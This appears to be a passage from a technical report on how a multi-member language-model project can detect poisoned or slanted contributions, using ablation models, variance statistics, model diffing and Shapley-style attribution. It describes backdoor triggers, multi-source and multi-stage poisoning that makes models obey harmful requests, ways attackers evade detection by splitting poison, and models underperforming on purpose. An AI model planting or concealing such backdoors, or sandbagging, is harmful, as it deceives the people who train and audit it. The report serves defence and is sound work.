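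This could cause the test to miss tampering in a project that builds on an openly available model, as Latam-GPT does with Llama 3.1 70B. Any member can download the same model, bias a copy, and contribute text that the copy generates. The joint model may absorb the bias strongly because it started from the same weights as the copy. The ablation models are a different size, so they cannot start from those weights. They might absorb very little of the bias, which would make the contribution look harmless.

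Tang and colleagues also found that models develop the ability to pick up a preference during training, separately from the ability to pass one on. A 160-million-parameter model a little over halfway through training passed its preference on to later versions of itself but picked up little. An ablation model that has trained only briefly may also be poor at picking up preferences. However, the slant that Draganov and colleagues studied passed between models from different companies, so a model's different origin protects it less when the text is ordinary prose instead of numbers.

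The testers can ask contributors which of their documents a model wrote, and which model wrote them. They can also train two models from the joint model's starting weights, one with the suspicious contribution and one without it. Training both is expensive at 70 billion parameters, although the testers could use a shorter training run than the joint model's.

### How well small models predict large ones

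AI developers routinely use small models to help choose their training data, and this usually works. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten collections of text, some from a single source such as Wikipedia, and measured how well each model predicted six kinds of test text. Collections that made small models better at a test generally did the same for models with 760 million parameters. This held even when the small models had 57 million parameters and took 175 times less compute to train.

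The agreement weakened at the bottom of the range. Models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less compute than the large models, agreed well with them on four of the six tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask factual questions. Design A is risky by this measure because its models take about 470 times less compute than the joint model, compared with about 110 times less for Design C and about 22 times less for Design B. The comparison is rough because the joint model and the ablation models are each more than ten times as large as their counterparts in the experiment.

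Khaddaj and colleagues found that on some tests, the small models did no better than random guessing, but the probabilities they assigned to the answers still tracked those of the large models across the different collections. A model too weak to write a login page may therefore still reveal the effect of institute 7's text. The testers can show it a half-written page and compare the probabilities it assigns to a secure and an insecure next line.

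Magnusson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of models. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, and measured how often small models' results predicted which of two collections would produce the better large model. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted this correctly about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the large models' compute. On two programming tests, the small models' success rates barely predicted the better collection, but the probability they assigned to the correct program predicted it about 80% of the time. Fitting a trend through several small sizes was no more accurate than using a single size, so there is little reason to pay for training the extra sizes.

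Four of the 25 collections closely resemble the test because each is the same large body of text with one kind of material removed, such as program code or posts from the website Reddit. The 80% may not apply to a project's own members, however. Even if it did, a ranking of ten institutes would have about nine of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, and the true figure could well be worse. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models predict well where the differences between collections are large compared with the chance differences between runs. Many of the 25 collections differ from each other in most of their text, whereas any two of the project's ablation models have eight of their nine contributions in common.

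### Why rare poison may be an exception

Both studies measured general abilities, which depend on billions of tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000. Ablations on small models could correctly predict how much Wikipedia helps a large model but not whether the large model would learn a rule from so little text, and neither study's measurements would have revealed that failure.

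Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of such gaps in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models of different sizes on the same mixture. The smaller models memorized almost none of the biographies, but above a critical size, models suddenly memorized most of them. The critical size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share of the text.

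The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies at 25% or less, and began to learn them only above 30%. Longer training did not help much. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still could not answer questions about the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times. The same jumps appeared when models were trained to calculate the slope of a line.

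Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by limited capacity. Training fills a model's capacity with whatever reduces its prediction errors most for the space it takes up. A small model uses all its capacity on common patterns in web text, but a larger one has room left over and at some point starts storing the biographies too. The theory predicts that the critical share falls as a power of the model's size, and the measurements matched this prediction.

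In the joint project, a 600-million-parameter model could therefore learn none of a contribution's rare material while the 13-billion-parameter model learns it thoroughly. Removing the contribution would then change nothing in the small models. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may indicate little or nothing about how larger ones will perform on a small specialised part of the data.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents sufficed at every size they tried, but that may not rule this out, because the two experiments required the models to store very different amounts. The biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, five for each person. A backdoor that turns text into gibberish is a single rule, and all 250 documents teach it. Such a rule takes up hardly any space and greatly improves the model's predictions on the poisoned text, so training favors storing it even in a small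 model. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

If it is right, small ablation models are adequate for detecting crude backdoors but much less so for elaborate ones. A contributor might want the joint model to give subtly bad advice about a long list of companies, or to act differently in many particular situations. Each case would need its own examples and its own share of the model's capacity, as the biographies did, so small models might learn none of them.

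The testers can get some protection by repeating part of the test with larger models. Training two 2-billion-parameter models, one on all the data and one on everything except institute 7's contribution, takes about 29% as much compute as the joint run. A project can therefore recheck one or two suspects but not all ten members, and it has to choose them based on the small models' results. A contribution whose effect appears only in large models would be rechecked only if the project had some other reason to suspect it or chose some members at random.

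## Measuring the difference between two models

The testers compare each ablation model with the reference model, never with the joint model, because differences in size and training recipe can hide those that come from the data. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Two models on either side of such a jump would disagree on thousands of questions even if their data came from the same sources.

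When size and recipe are held equal, a difference between the two models has only two explanations other than tampering. The ablation model may have been trained without some good text, or the two training runs may have turned out differently by chance.

### Allowing for lost text

Suppose institute 5 is honest and supplies nearly all of the project's Guaraní text. A model trained without its data writes poor Guaraní and makes more mistakes about Paraguay, so its answers often differ from the reference model's. If we judged institutes by those differences alone, institute 5 would look like the worst offender in the group.

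Every way of handling the gap left by institute 5's data distorts the comparison. The simplest is to leave the gap unfilled and train for a tenth fewer steps, but the ablation model is then slightly undertrained in everything, including skills unrelated to institute 5. Because training recipes make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, the testers also have to shorten that schedule.

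Developers who test training data often keep the amount of text equal across models. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of training text, describes experiments in which every model had 1.2 billion parameters and stopped at 150 billion tokens. Testers can match the amounts by repeating the other nine members' text. Each member then supplies about 11% of the total instead of 10%, which slightly strengthens any slant in its text. If institute 7 has hidden slightly too few poisoned documents for the reference model to learn a backdoor, the repeats might be enough to teach it to a model that lacks institute 5's data. Adding more text from the shared base instead avoids this problem but shifts the model towards the base's main language, which is often English.

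None of this replaces the Guaraní text that was removed. Guaraní text from elsewhere would, but there is little of it, and machine translations would introduce patterns from the translating model. A substitute can also hide tampering if it has the same slant the testers are looking for. Good substitutes are much easier to find for a member that supplies, say, Spanish court decisions.

Another control is to remove a matching amount of other data and compare the effects. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) used this control to study whether a small model learns more from words absent from a source passage than from words copied from it. It removed 48,105 tokens of the first kind for one model and 48,387 of the second for another, so the amount removed could not explain the difference between the models.

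A joint project already provides part of this control. If all ten contributions are about the same size, each ablation model trains on about a tenth less text, so the effects of having less text appear in all of them. To control for the loss of Guaraní, the testers can divide institute 5's contribution into newspapers, schoolbooks and court records, and train one model without each. All three models still learn the language, so if a suspicious behaviour vanishes only when the newspapers are missing, the loss of Guaraní cannot be the reason. This method fails if the tampering is spread across all three parts, because each model still trains on about two thirds of it.

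The testers can also check behavior that removing a language should not affect. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports that further training on Macedonian text mainly improved an existing model's recall of facts and did little for its understanding of passages. If Guaraní is similar, removing it should weaken the model's recall of facts about Paraguay. It should not make the model's Python code safer or its English answers about a minister less flattering, so a change like that is much more suspicious than a change in its Guaraní.

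### How large an effect must be

To separate real effects from seed variation, the testers train *r* reference models and *r* copies of each ablation model, all from different random seeds. For each behaviour, they calculate:

effect = mean over *r* reference runs − mean over *r* ablation runs

standard error = σ × √(2/*r*)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the behaviour across runs on the same data, or roughly how far a single run typically lies from the average. The standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated effect, is 1.41σ with one run of each model, 0.82σ with three and 0.45σ with ten.

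Testing ten contributors for 1,000 behaviours takes 10,000 comparisons. If no contribution had any effect, the usual scientific standard, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, would still produce about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves each with a risk of 0.0005%. If chance differences follow a bell curve, this puts the cut-off at about 4.6 standard errors, and the risk of even one false alarm in the whole test is at most 5%. (A later section describes a less strict method that uses decoys.)

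An effect of exactly 4.6 standard errors would be missed half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect must be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 5.4 in all:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 5.4 × σ × √(2/*r*)

The smallest detectable effect is 7.6σ with one run of each model, 4.4σ with three and 2.4σ with ten. Testing fewer behaviours helps much less than adding runs. With 20 behaviours instead of 1,000, it falls only from 4.4σ to 3.7σ at three runs. But ten runs of all eleven models would take about 23% as much compute as the joint run in Design A, 100% in Design C and 460% in Design B.

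The testers can use the nine ablation models that include institute 5's text as the comparison group for the model trained without it. With three runs of each model, the group has 27 runs, which lowers the smallest detectable effect from 4.4σ to 3.3σ without any extra training. If another institute's absence also changes the behaviour, the testers should leave the runs without that institute's text out of the group.

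All these figures assume that the testers know σ. If they estimate it from only three reference runs and three ablation runs, the cut-off rises from 4.6 to about 33 standard errors, because six runs can easily give similar results by luck. Pooling the variation within all eleven sets of three runs lowers the cut-off to about 6, if σ is the same for every set. The smallest detectable effect is then nearly 6σ.

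*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, compared two training collections using five runs on each, all with 400-million-parameter models. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and every run on the first collection beat every run on the second. A standard test gave *p* < 0.001, which is convincing for a single comparison, but 10,000 comparisons would produce about ten such results by chance. The gap of 5.2 standard errors would pass the cut-off of 4.6 if the true standard deviation were known, but not the cut-off of nearly 11 that applies when it is estimated from those ten runs alone.

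### How much models vary by chance

Madaan and colleagues measured σ on standard benchmarks by training ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. The table gives the standard deviations of the models' final scores and the effects that a test with 10,000 comparisons could detect, all in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | σ | Detectable with 3 runs | Detectable with 10 runs |
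|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.75 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.04 | 9.0 | 4.9 |

These models solved only about 12% of the HumanEval problems. Three runs could reliably show the effect of an institute's data only if that data accounted for nearly two thirds of that success.

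σ varies between training recipes. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the initial weights or data order can shift accuracy by 2–4% in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The number of questions doesn't reliably predict σ. In Madaan and colleagues' experiment, seed variation was generally well below the margin of error implied by the number of questions, but in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model repeatedly, it was about twice the implied margin. A project therefore has to measure σ for its own recipe.

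Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate the variation between training runs from a single run. At the Allen Institute for AI, they trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They compared the variation in scores between these runs with the fluctuation within a single run, measured on the last few saved versions of the model. Benchmarks that varied more between runs also fluctuated more within a run (*R*² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). For 34 of 39 benchmarks, 20 saved versions were enough to estimate the fluctuation to within about 20%. The testers can thus get a rough σ for each of their 1,000 behaviours without training extra models, though they should check a few against repeated training runs.

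Giving the reference and ablation models the same seeds might cancel some of the variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared a new training method with a baseline, using three seeds for each. The baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points, but the method's gain over the baseline with the same seed varied by only 0.2. But on a grammar test, the method seemed harmful with one seed (−0.3 points) and helpful with another (+0.9).

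Removing a contribution also changes the order in which the model receives the remaining text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the data order of a 300-million-parameter model produced almost as much variation in its prediction error as changing both the order and the initial weights. Matching the seeds takes no extra compute, so the testers may as well do it, but it might not reduce the number of runs they need.

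Seed variation does not always follow a bell curve, either. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in prediction error and finished well below the rest. If two runs in 50 fail, a project with 33 runs has about a 74% chance of at least one failure. A failed run without institute 5's text would make that text look valuable, while a failed reference run would make all ten contributions look harmful. The testers should decide in advance which signs of trouble disqualify a run.

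Individual answers vary more than scores do. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues' models agreed only moderately with others of the same size (a κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). A single changed answer about a border dispute is therefore not evidence of tampering, and testers need to compare rates over many questions.

### Benchmark scores and answer probabilities

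Benchmark scores can reveal sabotage if it lowers them by more than the thresholds in the table. They are less useful for finding a slant or a specific security hole, so testers need their own questions for those.

In the login-page example, σ includes the luck involved in generating 100 pages. If a model leaves the hole in 40% of pages on average, the rate in a sample of 100 will typically differ from that by up to 5 points, even without seed variation. Three runs could then reliably detect an effect of about 22 points, so they would detect institute 7's 38-point effect. Generating 1,000 pages would reduce this sampling error to about 1.5 points. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Generating several answers to each question therefore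 makes the test more sensitive for little extra compute.

The testers can avoid this randomness altogether by comparing probabilities, as with the half-written login page. To look for a slant, they can compare the probabilities of a flattering and a critical ending to the same sentence about a minister.

Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different text collections to measure how much less noisy probabilities can be than counts of solved problems. On MBPP, a programming test, the largest gap between any two collections was about twice the noise when they counted solved problems, and about 42 times the noise when they measured the probability of the correct program. Three runs would probably miss the first gap and easily detect the second.

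Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree more closely on the probabilities of common words and grammatical words than on those of rare words and content words. The names of politicians and companies, which matter most for detecting a slant, are probably among the noisier words, so the testers should average over many sentences about each politician or company.

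### Searching for unexpected behaviour

Automated searches look for behaviours that the testers did not think to cover with fixed questions. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches ordinary text for groups of words in particular contexts that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". The models don't have to hold a conversation, so the method suits ablation models that have not been trained as assistants.

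Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, searched chat models' answers for differences instead. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed and turned the recurring differences into hypotheses, which another model checked on 500 new prompts. In one trial, they compared a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The search found that the copy gave harmful advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the answers. In another trial, the copy had learned to assume that the user was a woman, but the search missed this because the assumption never appeared in the answers.

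Such a search can find a slant or a bad habit that shows in ordinary use, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts. It will also pick up differences due to chance. The testers can see how many to expect by first running the search on two reference models. They can then test the most suspicious differences on freshly trained models. With only 20 hypotheses left, the cut-off falls to about 3 standard errors, and ten new runs of each model can detect effects of 1.7σ.

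An auditing model could also question the models freely. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for testing such auditors. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to uncover than those learned from example conversations. This is mildly encouraging for a project that needs to detect poisoned documents. However, all 56 models were fine-tuned from one model, which may make them easier to audit than models that acquired a behaviour from a tiny part of a large training set.

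A model that hides what it can do is harder to catch. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which auditors judged whether each of five models was underperforming on purpose, and they classified only one correctly. The paper's own method compares the scores that two models assign to possible next tokens. This can expose words that a model has become more likely to use, even if they remain too unlikely to appear in its answers. The paper also describes a way to exaggerate the difference between two models while one of them writes, so that rare behaviours appear more often. Both methods would probably also exaggerate seed differences if the models were trained separately.

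### Comparing the models' internals

The testers can also compare the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, which represent what it has worked out so far. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference over all the samples at each of the first five token positions. They then translated these averages into words, or added one of them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With an average added, a model fine-tuned on false baking advice began to produce recipes in answer to unrelated requests.

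Given these results and at most five questions to each pair of models, an AI agent correctly identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Because ordinary text was enough to expose the training, testers would not need to guess the right question.

However, Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because the fine-tuning data all concerned one subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents failed. A joint project could contain several hundred thousand times as much unrelated text as poison. The method might find a slant that runs through a whole contribution, but it is unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents.

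Models trained separately from scratch are also harder to compare internally. A fine-tuned model keeps the internal layout of the model it was tuned from, so the testers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. With separately trained models, the 400th activation in one need not correspond to the 400th in the other. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study of GPT-2 models with different initial weights, in which only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts across models.

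Two models may hold much the same information but arrange it differently. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine 70-million-parameter models trained from different seeds and found that their layouts differed by what looked like a random rotation. A tool for picking out meaningful features in one model's activations failed completely on another's, but worked almost as well as on the original once McCann rotated the second model's activations to match the first. Nobody has shown that this holds for models with billions of parameters.

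A *crosscoder* is a tool that learns a common set of features for two models and shows which features belong to only one of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare two small models of different designs, trained separately on the same data. The crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though they had little in common, and it did not separate shared and unshared features as cleanly as crosscoders do for fine-tuned models.

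Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had more success by reserving some features for each model. They compared Meta's Llama with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without looking for either, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adjusting the Qwen feature turned censorship in Qwen's answers on or off. Their method could therefore help find political slants in a joint project, but in simulations it generally produced more false positives than the standard crosscoder. A reference model and an ablation model share nine tenths of their data, so any real differences will be smaller than those between Llama and Qwen.

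The testers can make internal comparison easier by starting all the models from the same partly trained one, as in the lower-compute version of Design C. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) did this to save computing power, training one model on 42 billion tokens and then continuing separately on different parts of the data. Models that start this way have the same internal layout at first, but the testers may still have to align them, because McCann found that layouts also rotate during a single run.

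## When contributors' effects overlap: training on many subsets

Leaving out one contributor at a time can fail, even if the testers know the trigger, when two members each supply enough of the same poison to create the backdoor. The threshold in experiments by Souly and colleagues was between 100 and 250 documents, so suppose it is 200. If institutes 3 and 7 each supply 250 poisoned documents for the same backdoor, all eleven models learn it and every contribution has an effect of zero.

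If they supply only 125 each, the test implicates both, but Design C, which adds one contribution at a time to trusted data, detects neither. A project that ran both designs would catch the pair in either case. It would still miss three institutes that supplied 125 documents each, because any two of them supply enough for the tampering to work and any one supplies too few.

| | 7 supplies 250 | 3 and 7 supply 250 each | 3 and 7 supply 125 each | 3, 5 and 7 supply 125 each |
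|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of leaving one out | 1 for institute 7 | 0 for all | 1 for each culprit | 0 for all |
| Effect of adding one to trusted data | 1 for institute 7 | 1 for each culprit | 0 for all | 0 for all |
| Pairs whose removal ends the backdoor, out of 45 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1 for institute 7 | ½ for each culprit | ½ for each culprit | ⅓ for each culprit |

(An effect of 1 means that the backdoor always works with the contribution and never without it. Honest institutes score 0 throughout. The Shapley value, defined below, divides the responsibility for a behaviour among the contributors.)

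Leaving out two contributors at a time identifies the culprits in all four cases. Ten contributors form 45 pairs, so this takes 45 models. When institutes 3 and 7 supply 250 documents each, all of these models have the backdoor except the one trained without both institutes. If each run used as much compute as in Design B, the 45 models and a reference model would take about 170% of the joint run's compute. Three institutes with 250 documents each would still go undetected. Leaving out every possible group of three takes 120 models, and training on every possible subset takes 1,024.

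Before training on many subsets, the testers can train one more model on the shared base alone. If all eleven models have the backdoor and the base-only model does not, at least two contributors must be supplying it. If the base-only model also has it, the base is poisoned.

### Several attackers at once

Members' poison can overlap even if they don't conspire. Two states may each want their own backdoor, and one model can hold several. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted up to seven backdoors in the same image classifier, each with its own trigger. The classifier learned them all, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Existing defences, which researchers had mostly tested against one attack at a time, did badly. Among those that kept the classifier usable, even the best completely failed to stop three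 attacks.

Language models can hold several backdoors too. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on three triggers at once. Each trigger's success rate was within two percentage points of its rate when they trained it alone.

Leaving out one contributor at a time works well against several attackers if their backdoors are separate, because each backdoor vanishes from a different ablation model. The method is less reliable when the backdoors strengthen each other. In a traffic-sign trial by Alex and colleagues, a backdoor triggered by a single pixel failed on its own but worked over 90% of the time when the data contained other attacks. If institute 7 had planted that backdoor and institute 3 one of the others, removing institute 3's data might disable institute 7's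 backdoor, and the testers would blame institute 3 for it.

Similar triggers also reinforce one another. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues used only "James Bond" as a trigger, the word "James" alone set off the backdoor 43% of the time. Adding triggers that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar", raised this rate to 71%.

A real attack can also need two sources of data, like the pair with 125 documents each. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used the same trigger to poison two later stages of training, one where the model learns from example answers and one where it learns from a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. Poisoning 2% of the examples of refusing harmful requests planted a backdoor, but clean preference training then suppressed it. Poisoning 5% of the preferences did little on its own.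 When both were poisoned, the finished model complied with harmful requests if the trigger appeared. If one institute had supplied the answers and another the preferences, checking each contribution separately would have cleared both.

A project should not rely on later training to remove overlapping backdoors, either. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a language model that uses software tools, then fine-tuned it on a new, unrelated backdoor. The fine-tuning erased about 56% of the backdoors planted singly, but only about 36% of those planted in groups of two to four.

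### Saturation

*Saturation* means a model has learned a behaviour so fully that removing some of the data that teaches it changes nothing. It hides poisoning by two institutes when each supplies enough to teach the behaviour alone, because the behaviour remains when either one is removed. It can also hide the poisoned parts of a single contribution. If institute 7 spreads 500 poisoned documents over ten archives, removing any one archive leaves about 450, which may still be enough to teach the behaviour.

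Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, measured saturation on a set of 50,000 small photographs. They had added a trigger to 50 of these and changed their labels, so that the model would misclassify other pictures containing the trigger. They trained models on random subsets of all sizes and recorded how confidently each model gave the attacker's label. Dropping up to half of the photographs at random left the attack unchanged. The attack lost its effect only in smaller subsets, with between half and a tenth of the photographs.

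Removing a single poisoned photograph from the full set should therefore do almost nothing. Lin and colleagues checked this in a similar trial with 20 poisoned photographs, retraining the model 39 times and leaving out one photograph each time. Many of the poisoned photographs had effects nearly as small as those of clean ones. More precise measurement would not have helped much, because the effects were small.

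Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, had the same difficulty with wrongly labelled data. They ranked training examples by how much each helped accuracy, then inspected them starting with the least helpful. For two of their three models, ranking by leave-one-out effects found the errors no faster than inspecting examples at random. Ranking by Shapley value found them sooner for all three. Whole datasets can have the same problem. *DU-Shapley* (2023), which values datasets from several owners, measured what each dataset added to a randomly drawn pool instead of the full one, because additions to large pools tend to change little.

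### The average marginal effect and the Shapley value

These difficulties have a common remedy, which is to measure what a contribution adds to many different subsets of the others, some small and some large. The *average marginal effect* is the average of these additions:

average marginal effect of *i* = average over random subsets *S* of [*U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*)]

*U*(*S*) is the rate of the behaviour in a model trained on *S*, and *S* never contains *i*. Lin and colleagues draw each subset by choosing an inclusion rate *p* at random, then including each of the other contributors with probability *p*.

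When institutes 3 and 7 supply 250 poisoned documents each, institute 7's text matters only if institute 3's is missing, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. When they supply 125 each, it matters only if institute 3's is present, which happens with probability *p*. At an inclusion rate of 90%, institute 7's effect is therefore 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, and at 10% the figures are reversed. Leaving out one contributor at a time is the special case where *p* is 1, so the only subset is everyone else, and adding one contribution to trusted data is the case where *p* is 0.

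If *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game. For *n* contributors, the formula is:

Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*) × sum over all *S* of { [*U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*)] / (number of subsets as large as *S*) }

The sum covers every subset of the other contributors. Dividing by the number of equally large subsets gives each size the same weight.

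Adding the contributors in random order, crediting each with the change it brings, and averaging over all orders gives the same result. If institutes 3 and 7 supply 250 documents each, the backdoor appears when the first one joins, and if they supply 125 each, it appears when the second one joins. Either way, each institute gets the credit in half of the orders, so both have a value of one half.

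According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the Shapley value is the only measure that meets four conditions of fairness. The conditions are that a contributor that never changes anything scores zero, interchangeable contributors score the same, scores for separate behaviours add up, and all contributors' scores sum to the total effect. The average marginal effect meets all of these except the last. With inclusion rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, each of the three institutes with 125 documents scores 0.4, for a sum of 1.2. This is acceptable to testers because they want to know whose score is clearly above zero, not how to divide a payment.

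A Shapley value of one half can belong to a member that supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor alone or to one that needed a partner, so it doesn't measure how guilty the member is. To tell the two cases apart, the testers have to go back to the separate results for leaving out and adding each contribution.

A state can also lower its institutes' scores by dividing the poison among them. If one of the two culprits with 125 documents splits them between two institutes, the backdoor needs the text of all three institutes, and each has a value of one third instead of one half. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) analyses this trick in data markets, where a seller with two names would collect two thirds of the payment instead of half. Testers should treat institutes under one government as a single contributor.

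Copying causes a different problem. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that Shapley values divide credit equally between an original and its copies. A library that had innocently copied institute 7's poisoned pages would get as much of the blame as the institute.

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values with real institutions as contributors. They used patient records from 22 British health centres to train models that predicted cancer diagnoses. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its data made the predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou think this was because its set of patients was unusual. Across all the centres, older people were more likely to have a diagnosis, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. A joint project could easily mistake data from an unusual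 set of patients for sabotage.

### How to estimate the effects from random subsets

With thousands of sources, nobody could train a model on every subset. Lin and colleagues estimate all the average marginal effects together from one pool of models:

1. Draw an inclusion rate, for example 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.
2. Include each source with that probability, and train a model on the sources included. Repeat both steps until the pool is large enough.
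3. Measure the behaviour in every model.
4. Code the presence or absence of each source as a number. At rate *p*, a source that is present gets 1/*p* and one that is absent gets −1/(1 − *p*), both divided by a constant √*v*.
5. Fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from these numbers. Each source's coefficient, multiplied by √*v*, estimates its average marginal effect.
6. Compare each source's coefficient with that of a decoy, and flag the sources that do clearly better.

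The coding in step 4 corrects for the varying rates. If the testers wrote 1 for present and 0 for absent, all sources would appear correlated, because subsets drawn at a high rate contain most of them. With the corrected coding, a source drawn at 20% counts as 5 when present and −1.25 when absent (before the division by √*v*), so its average is zero. The constant *v* is the average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the rates.

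Step 5 usually has fewer models than sources, so an ordinary regression would have no unique solution. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients. It minimises:

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute values of the coefficients

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits finding poisoned data if only a few sources matter. If *k* of *N* sources have an effect, the method needs on the order of *k* log *N* models, a number that grows very slowly with the number of sources.

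The decoys in step 6, known as *knockoffs*, are a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. Each source gets a decoy that the computer marks as present or absent at the same rates but doesn't use to choose the training data, so any coefficient the decoy receives is due to chance. The testers subtract the decoy's coefficient from the source's, counting negative coefficients as zero. For a harmless source, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of sources that fall below their decoys by at least a certain margin estimates how many harmless sources exceed theirs by that margin. The testers choose the lowest margin at which this estimate is at most a chosen share *q* of all the sources that exceed their decoys by that margin.

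Knockoffs limit only the proportion of false alarms among the flagged sources, and the formal guarantee is almost useless when there are few culprits. The guarantee is that the number of false alarms, divided by the sum of 1/*q* and the number of flagged sources, averages at most *q*. With *q* at 10%, a test that always flagged only one innocent contributor would satisfy it, because the ratio would be 1/11, or about 9%. A joint project should therefore use knockoffs to choose suspects and retrain models to confirm them.

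The method also handles sources within sources, such as contributors and their batches of documents. The testers choose contributors at one rate, then batches from those contributors at another. They analyse the contributors first, then repeat the regression with separate terms for the batches of any contributors they flag. Both analyses use the same pool of models. Since only step 2 involves training, the testers can also reuse the pool to check each of the 1,000 behaviours.

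### What the method found in trials

Lin and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of data. They planted the poison themselves, so they knew which sources the method should flag.

| Data | Sources | Poisoned sources | Models trained | Share of flagged sources that were poisoned | Share of poisoned sources found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, each a source | 49,970 | 20 | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
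| Small photographs, each a source | 50,000 | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten digits, grouped by writer | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Web photographs, grouped by address | 5,025 | 5 | 739 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Book reviews, grouped by reviewer | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The method rarely flagged an innocent source but often missed guilty ones. For a project that wants to avoid false accusations, this is better than the reverse. The result on web photographs is the most encouraging, because only 100 of about 1.2 million images were poisoned and the method required training far fewer models than there were sources.

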